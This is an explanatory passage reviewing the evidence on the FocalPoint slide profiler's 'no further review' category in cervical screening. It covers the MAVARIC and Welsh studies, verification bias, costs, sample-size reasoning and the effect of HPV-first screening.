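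The trial report also gives costs for using FocalPoint only to pick out NFR slides, with people reading all the others. It puts this at £5.18 a slide with rapid review and £5.01 without, compared with £5.29 for reading every slide manually. On these figures, reading the NFR slides manually would be worth the cost only if a health service valued each extra case of CIN2+ detected at £2,500 or more.

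The saving looks doubtful, however. The calculation with rapid review uses a staff cost of £1.46 per slide, which is the report's figure for full guided reading with FocalPoint. But a laboratory that used only the NFR category would still search nearly four fifths of its slides in full. Manual reading of a SurePath slide cost £2.63 in staff time, including £1.47 for the first reading. Skipping that reading on 21% of slides saves an average of about 31p per slide, but the machine added £1.06 to the cost of preparation. NFR alone would therefore have made each slide about 75p more expensive. The £1.06 may include guided-reading workstations that such a laboratory wouldn't need, so the true difference could be smaller. Even so, the scanner would have had to cost less than a third as much to pay for itself.

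### How firm the NFR result is

One weakness is that investigators could not recover the rank of 2,522 slides, or 10.8% of FocalPoint's paired group. These probably included the 728 slides that the machine had failed to read, since no unreadable slides appear among the ranked ones. The paired SurePath slides included 366 cases of CIN2+, 45 of which have no known rank. If NFR held the same share of these as of the ranked cases, it would contain one or two more than the ten known. If the machine had assigned the missing slides to NFR at random, the total would be about 20 of 366, or 5%. The missing data could therefore make the result somewhat worse but could hardly change the overall finding.

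A more serious problem is that 4,452 of the 4,569 women with NFR slides were never referred to colposcopy. The trial counted disease in a woman with an NFR slide mainly when manual reading of the same slide had led to her examination. If the manual reader also missed the abnormal cells, or the sample had none, her disease was not counted. The predictive values in the table are therefore upper estimates. The ten cases are those a laboratory would miss if it stopped reading NFR slides manually, and they don't measure the total disease among these women.

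All the readings were also done in one large laboratory. Its rates of abnormal slides were close to the English average, which is some reassurance. But FocalPoint adjusts to the stain and mix of patients at each site, so the fifth of slides it ranks lowest might contain more or less disease in another city.

### Why the American trials came out differently

In the manufacturers' trials, guided reading had been at least as good as manual reading, and with FocalPoint it had been much better. Several differences in trial design could explain why MAVARIC's results differed.

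The American trials scored readers against an expert grade for each slide. In Manchester, any result that led to colposcopy counted as a success, so readers' scores depended less on grading slides correctly and more on noticing faint abnormalities. HPV testing increased this difference by turning many borderline results into referrals. Guided readers in Manchester did worst on these borderline slides.

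Manual reading was also stronger in MAVARIC than in the FocalPoint trial, because Manchester gave every negative slide a rapid review, whereas the American laboratories in the FocalPoint trial rechecked an ordinary sample of theirs. That left guided reading less room to improve on manual reading. Both methods included rapid review, so it did not itself put guided reading at a disadvantage. It recovered 21 high-grade slides called negative on the first guided reading and 15 called negative on the first manual reading.

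It is also in FocalPoint's favour that MAVARIC tested only the system's 10 fields and NFR category, because the Manchester laboratory used its own rapid review instead of the machine-directed recheck used in the American trial.

The result agrees better with research that used biopsies and the same kind of slide for both methods. The figures from the Australian study by Roberts and colleagues give a relative sensitivity of 0.93, almost the same as in Manchester, though the Australian study was too small to rule out chance.

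Results from Scotland point the other way. In an evaluation there, described by Kitchener and colleagues, six laboratories randomly assigned about 110,000 samples to manual reading or the ThinPrep system. High-grade results made up 1.38% of the manual slides and 1.45% of the guided ones. The study compared slide results from different women and did not check them against tissue diagnoses. If its two groups were about equal in size, it was also more likely than not to miss an 8% loss. But guided readers in Scotland reported slightly more low-grade changes than manual readers, whereas guided readers in Manchester reported fewer. Laboratories may well differ in how readily their readers act on a doubtful cell in a selected field.

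### Two separate recommendations

In the trial's journal paper, *Automation-assisted versus manual reading of cervical cytology (MAVARIC)*, Kitchener and colleagues called the gain in specificity inconsequential and concluded that guided reading "cannot be recommended for primary cervical screening". They left room to reconsider if later evidence settled the concern about sensitivity and the costs improved.

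Kitchener and colleagues came to a different view of the no-further-review (NFR) category. They describe it as very reliable and say that it "warrants further consideration as a means of saving staff time", especially for routine samples. They do not recommend that laboratories adopt it. The trial had enough cases to judge guided reading, but NFR was a secondary question, and the estimate for women screened routinely was based on two cases.

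## How can anyone know what was missed on slides nobody read?

When a laboratory files a slide unread, the woman's doctor has no reason to examine her, so any disease the machine missed goes uncounted until her next test or until she has symptoms. To estimate what was missed, researchers have read the cleared slides anyway, checked where FocalPoint ranks slides already known to be abnormal, and waited to see which women later developed disease. The results mostly favour the machine, but they are less precise than they look. The most impressive result, from Wales, is based on slides that a person had looked over.

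### Disease that nobody looks for

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 women have CIN2+, and that the machine clears 2,500 slides, ten of them from women with the disease. People read the other 7,500 slides and catch 72 of the remaining 90 cases. Two of the ten women with cleared slides happen to see a doctor about bleeding, and biopsies find their disease as well. (The numbers are invented.)

| | In the records | In truth |
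|---|---|---|
| Women with CIN2+ | 74 | 100 |
| Women with CIN2+ whose slides the machine cleared | 2 | 10 |
| Share of disease on cleared slides | 2.7% | 10% |
| Negative predictive value of a cleared slide | 99.92% | 99.60% |

Doctors biopsy women with abnormal results but not those with negative ones, so a test seems to miss less disease than it does. Epidemiologists call this verification bias. Missed cases barely lower the negative predictive value, because so few of the women screened have the disease.

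Investigators could correct the bias by examining a random sample of the women with cleared slides. If they examined 500 of the 2,500 and found two cases, they would estimate ten in all. The sample has to be random, because if 25 of the women had gone to colposcopy for symptoms and two of them had CIN2+, applying that 8% rate to all 2,500 would give 200 cases, twice as many as exist among all 10,000 women. Colposcopy would also be unpleasant for hundreds of women who are almost certainly healthy, and the FocalPoint studies have relied on less direct checks.

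### Reading the cleared slides anyway

The simplest check is to have people read every slide, however the machine classified it. Confortini, Bonardi and colleagues (2003) did this with 14,145 smears from the Florence screening programme in *A feasibility study of the use of the AutoPap screening system*. The machine marked 2,398 smears (16.9%) as needing no further review (NFR) and rejected another 1,818. Ten experienced cytopathologists also read the smears in the ordinary way.

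Doctors eventually diagnosed high-grade CIN in 32 women. Conventional reading had detected 31 of them. AutoPap-assisted reading had detected 30 and led to fewer colposcopy referrals (147 against 179). Since assisted reading missed only two of the women, at most two can have had NFR slides. If the machine had cleared slides at random, about five of the women would have had NFR slides. With so few cases, though, the true share of high-grade disease missed could be as high as about a fifth.

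In Adelaide, Stevens, Milne and colleagues compared full manual reading with AutoPap-assisted reading on 6,000 archived smears (*Effectiveness of autopapsystem location-guided screening in the evaluation of cervical cytology smears*, 2004). Assisted reading was at least as good for high-grade slides but worse for low-grade ones, and worse at recognising unsatisfactory smears and infections. The machine selected most of the abnormal smears for human review. As in NeoPath's trial, an abnormality that both readings missed would have been counted as a true negative.

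The general weakness of this method is that a second reader finds only what they can recognise, and the abnormal slides that a machine clears may well be difficult for people too. The proportion found by a quick look is especially uncertain. Nuttall (2018), in *An evaluation of the quality improvement potential of computer assisted screening technology*, reports that rapid screening in Welsh laboratories caught 86% of high-grade slides. The earlier studies he lists give figures from 15% to 92%, though they do not all count the same grades of abnormality.

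Two independent readers would help estimate how many abnormal slides were missed. Suppose the first finds 12 abnormal slides in the NFR pile and the second finds ten, including eight that the first also found. The second reader has then caught eight of the first reader's 12, or two thirds. If the second reader catches two thirds of all the abnormal slides, there are about 15 in total. The readers found 14 between them, so they both missed about one. Some slides are probably hard for everybody, which would make this estimate too low.

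A reader who knows that the machine has cleared a slide may also look at it less carefully. In MAVARIC, Kitchener and colleagues avoided this by hiding the machine's results from the manual readers. They found that 3.1% of known CIN2+ cases were on NFR slides.

### Eleven slides in Wales

Nuttall's CAESAR study ran in four Welsh laboratories between 2006 and 2011. FocalPoint scanned 45,317 SurePath slides, and staff did a rapid review of those it marked NFR.

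The first phase went smoothly. Of 2,842 NFR slides, the laboratories' final results were negative for 2,753, borderline or mildly abnormal for 77, inadequate for 11 and severely abnormal for one. During the second phase, in December 2009 and January 2010, high-grade slides began to appear among those marked NFR. Nuttall lists 11, from nine runs of the machine. Biopsies found CIN3 in seven of the women and CIN2 in two. Three of the CIN3 cases came from a single run.

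Nuttall writes that this "severely undermined" confidence in the technology. The laboratories photographed the slides and shared the images with BD. Some slides had dense clumps of tissue, and others had small abnormal cells, sometimes on their own. Both are hard for any reader to interpret, so the obvious suspicion was that the software could not recognise them.

Investigators concluded that the machine was working to specification. When staff scanned the affected batches again with the NFR threshold set to zero, so that the machine could not clear any slides, abnormal cells appeared in the fields it selected. The software could find the cells, but it had still ranked the slides in the lowest group.

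Nuttall's explanation is that Llandudno and Wrexham had an unusual amount of high-grade disease. Staff had calibrated the machine once, on 250 slides, and used that calibration for all four laboratories. Nuttall calls the effect "algorithm super-saturation". When there are more abnormal slides than the calibration allowed for, some displace others from the high ranks, and some of the displaced slides fall into NFR.

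NeoPath's patents imply much the same danger, since a rule that clears a share of slides can go wrong when the share with disease changes. The rescans support the explanation but don't prove it. At least two of the 11 slides came from the Royal Gwent Hospital, which Nuttall does not name among the laboratories with a surge, though a shared calibration could have spread the problem there. BD responded by raising the initial calibration to 1,000 slides and adding continuous checks.

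The laboratories learned of the problem within weeks because people were still looking at NFR slides. If the slides had gone straight to the archive, the first sign might have been a cluster of CIN3 at the women's next tests, up to three years later. In Manchester, the same kind of rapid review had missed all four women with CIN3 or worse whose slides were classed as NFR. Rapid review may be better at revealing that a machine has drifted than at finding disease on slides that show very little of it.

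### Where known abnormal slides rank

A much cheaper approach is to check how the machine ranks slides that people have already called abnormal. Abnormal slides are scarce in routine work, and this method uses all of them.

In the Geneva study, Vassilakos and colleagues had machine rankings for 352 slides graded ASCUS or worse. The machine placed 297 (84%) in quintiles 1 to 3 and the other 55 in quintile 4, quintile 5 or NFR. All 45 slides with HSIL or cancer were in the top three quintiles, so none was NFR.

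Even with a result of 45 out of 45, the true share of such slides that rank low could be as high as one in 15, by the rule of three. Vassilakos and colleagues also left out 12 abnormal slides, two of them HSIL, because those women had no HPV result. The missing HPV tests were probably unrelated to the slides' ranks, but if both HSIL slides had ranked low, the observed share would have risen from zero to 4%.

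*Performance and reproducibility of gynecologic cytology interpretation using the FocalPoint system* (Stein, Fregnani and colleagues, 2013) covers 10,165 consecutive slides from the Barretos Cancer Hospital in Brazil. Quintiles 1 and 2 contained 83% of the slides graded ASCUS or worse, and quintile 5 contained no slides graded HSIL or worse. This is good evidence that the ranking works, since quintile 5 is the group next to NFR. The researchers also compared manual and automated screening against biopsies and found no significant difference between them.

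The design at Barretos shows how verification bias can enter even when a study uses biopsies. Stein, Fregnani and colleagues (2015) describe it in *Cervicovaginal cytology in patients undergoing pelvic radiotherapy using the Focalpoint system*, a related analysis of 9,345 slides from the same hospital. Cytotechnologists first read the slides manually as part of routine care. About a year later, the same people reread them with FocalPoint's guidance, without seeing the women's clinical details. Among women who had never had radiotherapy, 131 with an abnormal manual reading had CIN2+, as did 126 with an abnormal guided reading.

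The two totals are close, but the biopsies presumably followed from the routine manual readings. If only the later guided reading picked up a woman's disease, she may never have had the biopsy that would have confirmed it, so the comparison favours manual reading. For an NFR slide, the same bias favours the machine, because a lesion that the manual reader also missed would not count as a miss by the machine.

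Every ranking study has that limit, because someone has to find a slide abnormal before anyone can ask where it ranks. For example, in *Sensitivity of AutoPap Primary Screening System with Location-Guided Screening*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2003) drew a random sample of 241 slides with atypical cells and rescreened them manually and with the machine. The sample came only from slides on which people had already seen something abnormal. A set of only abnormal slides is also very different from a normal day's work, and the Welsh episode suggests that a slide's rank can depend on what else goes through the machine.

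Some studies of the same technology do not bear on NFR. In *Impact of the AutoPap (currently Focalpoint) primary screening system location guide use* (2003), cytologists reinterpreted 481 smears while looking only at the areas the machine had marked. This tests the machine's location guide, which is not used for NFR slides because they are archived without review.

### Waiting for later disease

Researchers can look for missed disease by following the women, which avoids relying on what a reader saw. If the machine clears slides from women with precancer, more of the women it cleared should be found to have CIN2+ at a later test. To check NFR before the Welsh programme adopted it, Nuttall compared women whose slides were NFR with women whose slides people had read in full and called negative.

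| | NFR slides | Manually read negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Slides | 8,130 | 93,473 |
| CIN2+ within two years | 9 (0.11%) | 208 (0.22%) |
| CIN2+ within three years | 19 (0.23%) | 366 (0.39%) |
| Cancers within three years (included above) | 2 | 21 |

Within three years, about one woman in 430 had CIN2+ after an NFR result, compared with one in 255 after a manual negative. *A retrospective validation of the FocalPoint GS slide profiler NFR technology* (2019) reports that the differences were statistically significant at two years (P = 0.043) and three years (P = 0.027). It concludes that NFR has a higher "negative predictive potential" than manual screening.

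That conclusion is too strong, because it rests on 8,130 NFR slides that had all also had a negative rapid review by a person. The 11 high-grade slides from the second phase would not be among them, because the laboratories had reported those as abnormal. A laboratory that left NFR slides unread would have missed those 11. Adding back the nine women with confirmed CIN2+ raises the three-year total from 19 to 28, or 0.34%. That is still slightly below 0.39%, but chance could easily explain the difference.

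Even 28 may be too few, because the rapid reviewers also removed borderline and mildly abnormal slides from the NFR group, and some of those women may have had CIN2+. Nuttall puts NFR at a fifth of the 45,317 slides, which would be about 9,060, or roughly 900 more than he followed. If people reported 3% of them as something other than negative, as in the first phase, that would explain only about 280 of the missing slides. Some of the rest could belong to women who moved away.

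The two groups also differ from the start. The NFR group consists of the least suspicious slides, while the manual group includes every slide that a person called negative, including those with inflammation or a few doubtful cells. Women with completely bland slides may be at lower risk however their slides are screened. A fair comparison would use manually read slides that the machine had also ranked lowest.

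Nuttall also followed 19,655 women whose slides had gone through FocalPoint's 10-field review, and 105 of them (0.53%) had CIN2+ within three years. Adding these women to the NFR group gives a combined FocalPoint rate of 0.45% (124 of 27,785), higher than the manual group's 0.39%. So FocalPoint may have divided the women into a lower-risk and a higher-risk group without improving the overall result.

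Nuttall takes the high rate after 10-field review as evidence against guided reading, which could partly explain it. But English screening authorities had told British laboratories not to use such systems for primary screening while MAVARIC was running, so those slides presumably had a full manual reading as well. If so, the higher rate would reflect the women's risk more than the quality of the reading.

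Follow-up had ordinary problems too. Wales invited women every three years, so many of them would have had their next routine test near the end of follow-up or just after it. Anyone who didn't attend counted as free of disease. This would matter little if attendance was the same in both groups, but the laboratories allocated slides by arrival date and machine availability rather than at random, so attendance may have differed.

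Later disease is also a poor measure of reading errors. Some of it is new, and some was already present but left no cells on the slide. Vassilakos and colleagues cite earlier Swiss work in which sampling accounted for about two thirds of false-negative smears. At that rate, a better reader could have caught at most about 120 of 366 later cases that followed negative manual readings. A machine could therefore make noticeably more reading errors than people do and raise the total number of later cases only modestly.

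### Cancers and glandular disease

Missed cancers, the most important errors, are too rare for any of these studies to measure reliably. In Wales, two women had cancer within three years of an NFR result, or about 2.5 per 10,000, compared with 2.2 per 10,000 after manual negatives. Nuttall found no significant difference, but was unlikely to detect one with only two cases. Those two cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 9 per 10,000, so the rate after NFR could have been much lower than after manual negatives or about four times as high.

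The manual rate in Wales seems typical. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* covers about three million screening smears taken in Poland from 2010 to 2013 and counts 613 women with invasive cancer after a negative smear, or 2.1 per 10,000 negative results.

The Polish investigators requested the old slides of women who had developed cancer. They mixed in two randomly selected slides for every case so that the experts rereading them would not know which came from the women with cancer. This is a good way to learn whether the old slides showed any abnormality, and a laboratory could use it for NFR slides, but it depends on finding them. Polish laboratories refused or were unable to supply about 30% of the slides from the women with cancer. An NFR audit would also need each slide's original rank, and even the MAVARIC investigators could not recover about a tenth of the ranks.

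The largest gap in the evidence is on glandular disease, which is uncommon. Few studies have examined how FocalPoint ranks it. Only one of the ten women with CIN2+ on NFR slides in Manchester had glandular disease, and one of the 11 Welsh slides had atypical glandular cells as well as a squamous abnormality. Two slides from two large studies are too few to estimate a miss rate, particularly since nobody knows how many glandular lesions went unnoticed.

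Human readers are not a reliable standard either. *False negative Papanicolaou tests in women with biopsy proven* (2022) examines negative Pap tests from women with glandular lesions and attributes nearly half of them to sampling and nearly half to misreading. Those who misread the slides usually mistook the abnormal cells for harmless reactive cells or cells from the lining of the womb. A person who makes the same mistake when checking an NFR slide will count the machine's error as a correct result.

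### How many women would settle it?

Suppose a health service will accept unread slides only if fewer than one in 1,000 come from women with CIN2+. If 1% of all women screened have CIN2+ and the machine clears a quarter of the slides, then of every 10,000 women screened, 100 have CIN2+ and 2,500 have slides that go unread. At a rate of one in 1,000, the unread slides would include 2.5 missed cases, or 2.5% of all CIN2+ cases.

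This calculation assumes for now that investigators can examine every woman with a cleared slide and never miss disease. If the true rate of disease among these women were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of finding no cases among *n* of them would be 0.999 to the power *n*. That chance falls below 5% at 2,995 women, close to the 3,000 given by the rule of three.

They are unlikely to find nothing, however, and every case makes the study larger:

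| Cases found | Women needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17,000 |

A good machine could easily fail the smallest of these studies. If its true rate is one in 2,000, half the permitted level, a group of 3,000 women will include 1.5 cases on average, and the chance of finding none is only 22%. For such a machine to have about an 80% chance of passing, investigators would need to examine roughly 19,500 women with cleared slides. If the machine clears 22% of slides, they would have to scan almost 90,000. If only 70% of the women with cleared slides come back to be examined, they would have to scan about 127,000, nearly three times as many as in the Welsh study.

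A study of cancer would have to be larger still. To show that the cancer rate after an NFR result is less than double the Polish rate of 2.1 per 10,000, investigators would have to follow about 46,000 women with cleared slides, assuming that the true rate is no higher than in Poland.

A study that waits for later disease needs a comparison group, ideally one whose slides the machine has ranked just as low. A limit of one in 1,000 would also be the wrong test for such a study, because human readers would fail it. In Wales, one woman in 255 had CIN2+ within three years of a negative manual reading.

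A laboratory could reduce the number of examinations by testing the fluid left over from NFR samples for HPV and referring only the women who test positive. In Geneva, about 9% of the low-ranked samples were HPV-positive, so checking 19,500 women would require about 1,800 colposcopies. The count of missed disease would still leave out any woman whose disease the HPV test did not detect.

Laboratories can also keep checking after they adopt the machine. The *Executive summary* of an Italian technology assessment calls the NFR classification reliable, but suggests that laboratories compare NFR results with women's earlier tests and clinical details, and perhaps reread some slides at random. A laboratory with 80,000 slides a year would have about 17,600 marked NFR. If one in 1,000 of these were a case, rereading a random tenth would find fewer than two cases a year, and the laboratory would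 need 11 years to reread 19,500 slides.

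## Did laboratories leave slides unread, and what did HPV testing change?

From 2012, some British laboratories let FocalPoint replace the first full reading of about a fifth of their slides. A person still looked over each of those slides for a minute or two, so British laboratories never used the "no further review" (NFR) category quite as its name suggests. American laboratories may file cleared slides without anyone looking at them, and their billing codes could be used to find out how often they do. Since 2012, many countries have started testing for human papillomavirus (HPV) first and reading slides only from women who test positive. Those women are at much higher risk, so a cleared slide is far less reassuring for them.

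### From MAVARIC to a national guide

The MAVARIC investigators had said only that NFR deserved further consideration. Within months, in July 2011, the NHS Cancer Screening Programmes, which ran screening in England, approved NFR based on the trial, according to LabMedica's *Automated Cervical Cancer Screening Technology Identifies "All Clear" Samples* (2011). That article drew on an announcement by the machine's British distributor, Source BioScience.

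Wales was the first to adopt NFR. Its screening service signed a contract in 2010 with an option for automated imaging, which Source BioScience (2010) expected it to take up early in 2011. But the service adopted NFR from 1 January 2012, as Source BioScience's *National Health Service Publishes Implementation Guidelines* (2011) announced.

Denton, Nuttall and colleagues (2013) set out the rules for England in *Implementation of 'No Further Review' (NFR) using the BD FocalPoint Slide Profiler*. They knew the evidence well, since Nuttall had run the Welsh study and Desai, another of the four authors, had worked on MAVARIC. They write that several studies had shown NFR to be safe, with a sensitivity "at least equivalent" to that of a first human reading. That overstates what MAVARIC found. The slides the machine cleared included ten known cases of CIN2+. Human readers found most or all of them,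 and a laboratory that relied on the machine alone would have missed all ten.

| | American licence | English guide, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Most slides the machine may clear | 25% of those it processes | 25% of each batch |
| Human check of cleared slides | None required | A quick look at every one |
| Women at high risk | Laboratory must exclude them | Laboratory may include them |
| Ages | No limit | 25 to 64 |
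| Slide type | Smears, then SurePath as well | SurePath only |

The English guide was stricter than the American licence in most respects but looser on high-risk women. Citing MAVARIC, it let laboratories clear slides from colposcopy clinics and from women with earlier abnormal results. But Kitchener and colleagues had found eight of the ten missed cases among such women.

Denton and colleagues may have wanted to keep the mix of slides steady. They call it vital to spread slides from every source evenly across the machine's runs, because an unusual batch could upset the ranking. But a laboratory could have preserved the mix by scanning the high-risk slides and still read them in full.

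### Keeping the machine in line

Under the English rules, FocalPoint cleared a slide only if its score fell below a threshold from the last calibration and was among the lowest quarter of its batch. If 60 slides in a batch of 200 scored below the threshold, the machine cleared the lowest 50 and sent the other ten to a person. If more than 5% of the last 1,000 slides had scored below the threshold but still gone to a person like those ten, the threshold probably no longer suited the women being screened, and the machine recalibrated.

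Calibration used 1,000 consecutive slides and took place at least monthly. A laboratory also needed to recalibrate if it changed its stain or merged with another laboratory. Publicity could make recalibration urgent too, because news coverage had previously brought in a sudden rush of women from a high-risk age group. The trouble that Welsh laboratories had with a single, smaller calibration presumably influenced these rules.

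Every cleared slide then got a quick look, either after the main reading (rapid review) or before it (rapid preview). Laboratories used the results to calculate FocalPoint's sensitivity, as they would for a member of staff, and updated the figure over each year. That figure would overstate FocalPoint's sensitivity, because it leaves out abnormalities that the reviewer also missed.

The laboratory's lead consultant was responsible for the cleared slides, as for any negative slide that no consultant had seen. A consultant who signs out a cytoscreener's negative can ask what the cytoscreener saw, but the only person to ask about a cleared slide is someone who looked at it for 90 seconds.

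### How much use did NFR get?

By February 2013, five NHS centres had adopted FocalPoint and the seventh machine was on its way to York, according to Source BioScience's *York Teaching Hospital Signs Up BD FocalPoint™* (2013). York expected to read 90,000 slides a year. If all seven machines had handled that many, they would have scanned 630,000 of the 3.9 million tests done annually in England and Wales. At the Welsh clearance rate, about 130,000 slides, or 3% of all tests, would not have had a full reading. This is a rough estimate, and laboratories may have bought more machines later. In 2018 Nuttall said the technology was still in use.

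The brand of slide was one obstacle to wider use. Only laboratories that used SurePath could adopt NFR, and Source BioScience's *Half Year Report for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2013* (2013) put SurePath's share of the screening programme at about half. A laboratory that used the other brand would first have had to change its supplier and the kit in every clinic that sent it samples. North Staffordshire was the first NHS trust to switch, and Source BioScience says access to FocalPoint was instrumental in that decision.

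Some Italian laboratories kept a rapid review of cleared slides too. American laboratories could most easily archive a scanned slide without anyone looking at it, and American billing codes distinguish this practice from screening that includes human review. Aetna's *Cervical Cancer Screening and Diagnosis*, an insurer's coverage policy, lists code 88174 for a liquid-based slide that an automated system screens and code 88175 for one that a person also rescreens or reviews. Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, has a similar pair, G0144 and G0145.

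Aetna gives no claim counts, so the codes show what American laboratories can bill for, not what they do. Even with counts, the ratio between the codes would be hard to interpret, because a person always reviews slides read with the ThinPrep Imaging System, which puts them under 88175. If FocalPoint screened one in ten of the slides billed under either code and its owners cleared 20% of those as NFR, only 2% of the claims would be for machine-only screening. That low share would reflect how few laboratories owned the machine rather than distrust of NFR.

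### Staff, volume and price

The British case for NFR was mainly about staff. The health service had promised women their results within 14 days, and laboratories struggled to recruit cytoscreeners. Nuttall reports that several British laboratories could not have continued screening without NFR.

He also modelled the costs for Wales, which had about 220,000 slides a year. Staff could read about 147,000 of them in normal hours and had to read the rest on overtime. The machine would clear about 46,000 slides.

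| Annual figure | If cleared slides save normal hours | If they save overtime |
|---|---|---|
| Labour saved by NFR | £291,906 | £399,184 |
| Labour saved by using the machine for quality checks | £12,874 | £12,874 |
| Cost of the FocalPoint contract | £420,000 | £420,000 |
| Net loss | £115,220 | £7,942 |

The overtime column fits Wales better, because all 46,000 cleared slides would have come from the 72,500 that staff were reading on overtime. The overtime savings would have very nearly covered the cost of the machine. At the same contract price, a service would have broken even at roughly 224,000 slides a year if it saved overtime, or 303,000 if it saved normal hours.

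An Italian study put the break-even point much lower, at 60,000 slides a year, but it assumed that the machine would clear 30% of them, more than the American licence or the English guide allowed. A laboratory would need about 86,000 slides a year to clear the same 18,000 at the Welsh rate. York, with 90,000, would have just reached that number, though its workload had been only 54,000 before it took over screening from Hull and the East Riding.

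The £420,000 is hard to reconcile with the distributor's figures. Source BioScience valued the Welsh agreement at up to £0.6 million for the three and a half years to July 2015, or about £170,000 a year. It later put its income from all seven British machines at £0.6 million a year. Nuttall's contract may have covered more equipment or services. But at £170,000, Wales would have saved about £135,000 a year even before counting overtime. So whether NFR saved money depended mostly on the price a laboratory could negotiate, which was also the weak point in MAVARIC's costings.

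### Looking again anyway

The labour saving also depended on staff doing only a quick check. Nuttall heard anecdotally that some staff did not seem to trust the machine and lengthened their rapid reviews until each was almost another full reading. Most respondents to his survey accepted the technology, but only seven of the 14 questionnaires came back, and two of the seven respondents preferred manual screening.

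Laboratories gain much less from the scanner if reviewers don't trust it to clear slides. In the Manchester timings, a full reading takes 5.3 minutes and a rapid review 1.5, so an ordinary negative slide takes 6.8 minutes. A cleared slide needs only the rapid review, which saves 78% of that time. If the reviewer spends five minutes on it instead, the saving drops to 26%, and the laboratory still has to pay for the scanner.

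It is hard to blame the reviewers, because high-grade slides had already turned up in Wales among those marked NFR, and anyone who missed the next one would have to explain why. Any laboratory that keeps a human check faces an awkward choice. A brief look saves time but, as in Manchester, may find little of the serious disease, while a look long enough to find it uses up the time the machine was supposed to free.

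### The virus test comes first

In HPV-first screening, the laboratory tests each sample for high-risk types of HPV. If the test is negative, the woman returns to routine screening and nobody reads a slide. If it is positive, the laboratory prepares a slide from the same sample, and a cytoscreener reads it to help decide whether she needs colposcopy.

The Netherlands switched to primary HPV testing in January 2017. Australia followed on 1 December 2017, which Cancer Council Australia's *Evidence review for recommendations chapter 6* gives as the earliest date a woman there could have had a primary HPV test. Wales switched in 2018, England in 2019, Scotland in 2020 and Northern Ireland in 2023.

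The United States has not switched entirely from Pap tests to HPV tests. Aetna's policy, which follows national recommendations, covers a Pap test every three years for women aged 21 to 29. For women aged 30 to 65, it covers an HPV test every five years, a Pap test every three years, or both together every five years. Many American slides therefore still come from ordinary screening, the setting for which the FDA licensed NFR.

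IBMS's *Digital cytology in cervical screening* (2026), a position paper from the professional body for British laboratory scientists, uses an estimate of 479,125 slides a year for England, about an eighth of the number in 2011–12. If the Welsh workload fell by the same proportion, FocalPoint would save Wales about £50,000 a year at overtime rates, well below even the lower contract price.

An HPV test also works as a rule-out, on a larger scale than NFR. FocalPoint could clear at most a quarter of slides, whereas most women test negative for HPV and need no slide reading. FocalPoint looks for abnormal cells, as a cytoscreener does, and can fail on the same scanty or crowded slides. The HPV test looks for the virus that causes the disease, and may find it even when no abnormal cells have reached the slide. Most women who carry the virus do not have precancer, so Nuttall calls the test "a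 test of risk, not a test of disease", and the programmes still need people to read slides.

The smaller workload has not ended the staff shortage that made NFR attractive. IBMS cites a 2024 survey that found 60 vacancies among 426 cytology posts in England, Scotland and Wales. In the year to March 2024, 89% of women in England got their results within 14 days, against a target of 98%.

### The same machine in a riskier group

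A laboratory short of staff might still want a machine to clear some of the remaining slides, but disease is much more common among the women those slides come from. In Geneva, about one sample in ten was HPV-positive. If that tenth includes nearly all the women with CIN2+, a prevalence of 1.5% among all women becomes about 15% among the HPV-positive women, whose slides people still read.

Bayes' rule gives the effect on a cleared slide. Let *p* be the share of women with disease, *a* the share of diseased women's slides that the machine clears, and *b* the share of healthy women's slides that it clears. The chance that a cleared slide comes from a woman with disease is

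*ap* / (*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*)).

MAVARIC suggests values of about 3% for *a* and 22% for *b*. The table applies them to an invented population of 200,000 women, first with FocalPoint scanning every slide and then with it scanning only those from HPV-positive women. For simplicity, the table assumes that the HPV test misses nobody with disease.

| | Every woman's slide | HPV-positive women's slides only |
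|---|---|---|
| Slides scanned | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| From women with CIN2+ | 3,000 (1.5%) | 3,000 (15%) |
| Cleared, woman has CIN2+ | 90 | 90 |
| Cleared, woman does not | 43,340 | 3,740 |
| CIN2+ per 1,000 cleared slides | 2.1 | 23.5 |

The machine misses 90 cases in both columns, but it avoids far fewer readings in the second. When it scans everyone's slides, the laboratory avoids 483 readings for each missed case. When it scans only HPV-positive women's slides, the laboratory avoids 43. In Nuttall's model, each cleared slide saved about £6.34 of staff time in normal hours, so the saving per missed case is roughly £3,060 in the first column and £270 in the second. A health service might hesitate to spend £3,060 on reading slides to find another woman with treatable disease, but it would be odd not to spend £270.

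All this assumes that *a* and *b* stay fixed when the population changes, which is doubtful. In MAVARIC's non-routine samples, where disease was also more common, the machine cleared 8% of the known cases, although that figure is based on only eight cases. If *a* were 8% among HPV-positive women, about 60 in every 1,000 cleared slides would come from women with CIN2+.

Recalibration could also raise *a*. If BD calibrated the machine on HPV-positive women's slides and still aimed to clear around a fifth of them, the threshold would probably have to rise, and more slides from women with disease would fall below it.

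The other share, *b*, might fall, because many HPV-positive women without CIN2+ have mildly abnormal cells and the machine might clear fewer of their slides. Disease would then be more common among the cleared slides, since the same 90 diseased slides would be part of a smaller total. With *b* at 15%, 34 of every 1,000 cleared slides would come from women with CIN2+.

Nuttall provides a little direct evidence that slides from HPV-positive women can rank low. Among women having an HPV test after treatment for CIN, about 8% of all tests were positive with an NFR slide, and less than 1% were positive with a quintile 1 slide. FocalPoint would therefore clear some HPV-positive women. The higher figure for NFR slides doesn't mean that an NFR result makes infection more likely, since most slides from successfully treated women probably rank low.

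There is some case for clearing such slides. England invites HPV-positive women with negative slides back after a year instead of three or five, so a missed lesion would have less time to grow. Nuttall suggests that engineers could adapt FocalPoint's algorithm to a population with more disease. But when Denton and colleagues wrote their guide, nobody had tested the existing NFR category on HPV-positive women, and they barred laboratories from using it in the English pilots of HPV-first screening.

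American laboratories that do both cytology and HPV testing on every woman could instead reserve NFR for women whose HPV test is negative, among whom disease is very rare. But that rarity is also a reason not to make the slide at all.

### FocalPoint today

The English programme marked its NFR guide as withdrawn in January 2020 because it no longer uses the equipment, according to the government's *Cervical screening* page on FocalPoint. HPV-first screening had removed most of the slide-reading work, and the type of slide had also changed. The NHS had allowed NFR only on SurePath slides. NHS readers have had no routine exposure to SurePath since at least 2019, according to *Reviewing historic SurePath slides*, guidance for staff who re-examine old slides from women with cancer.

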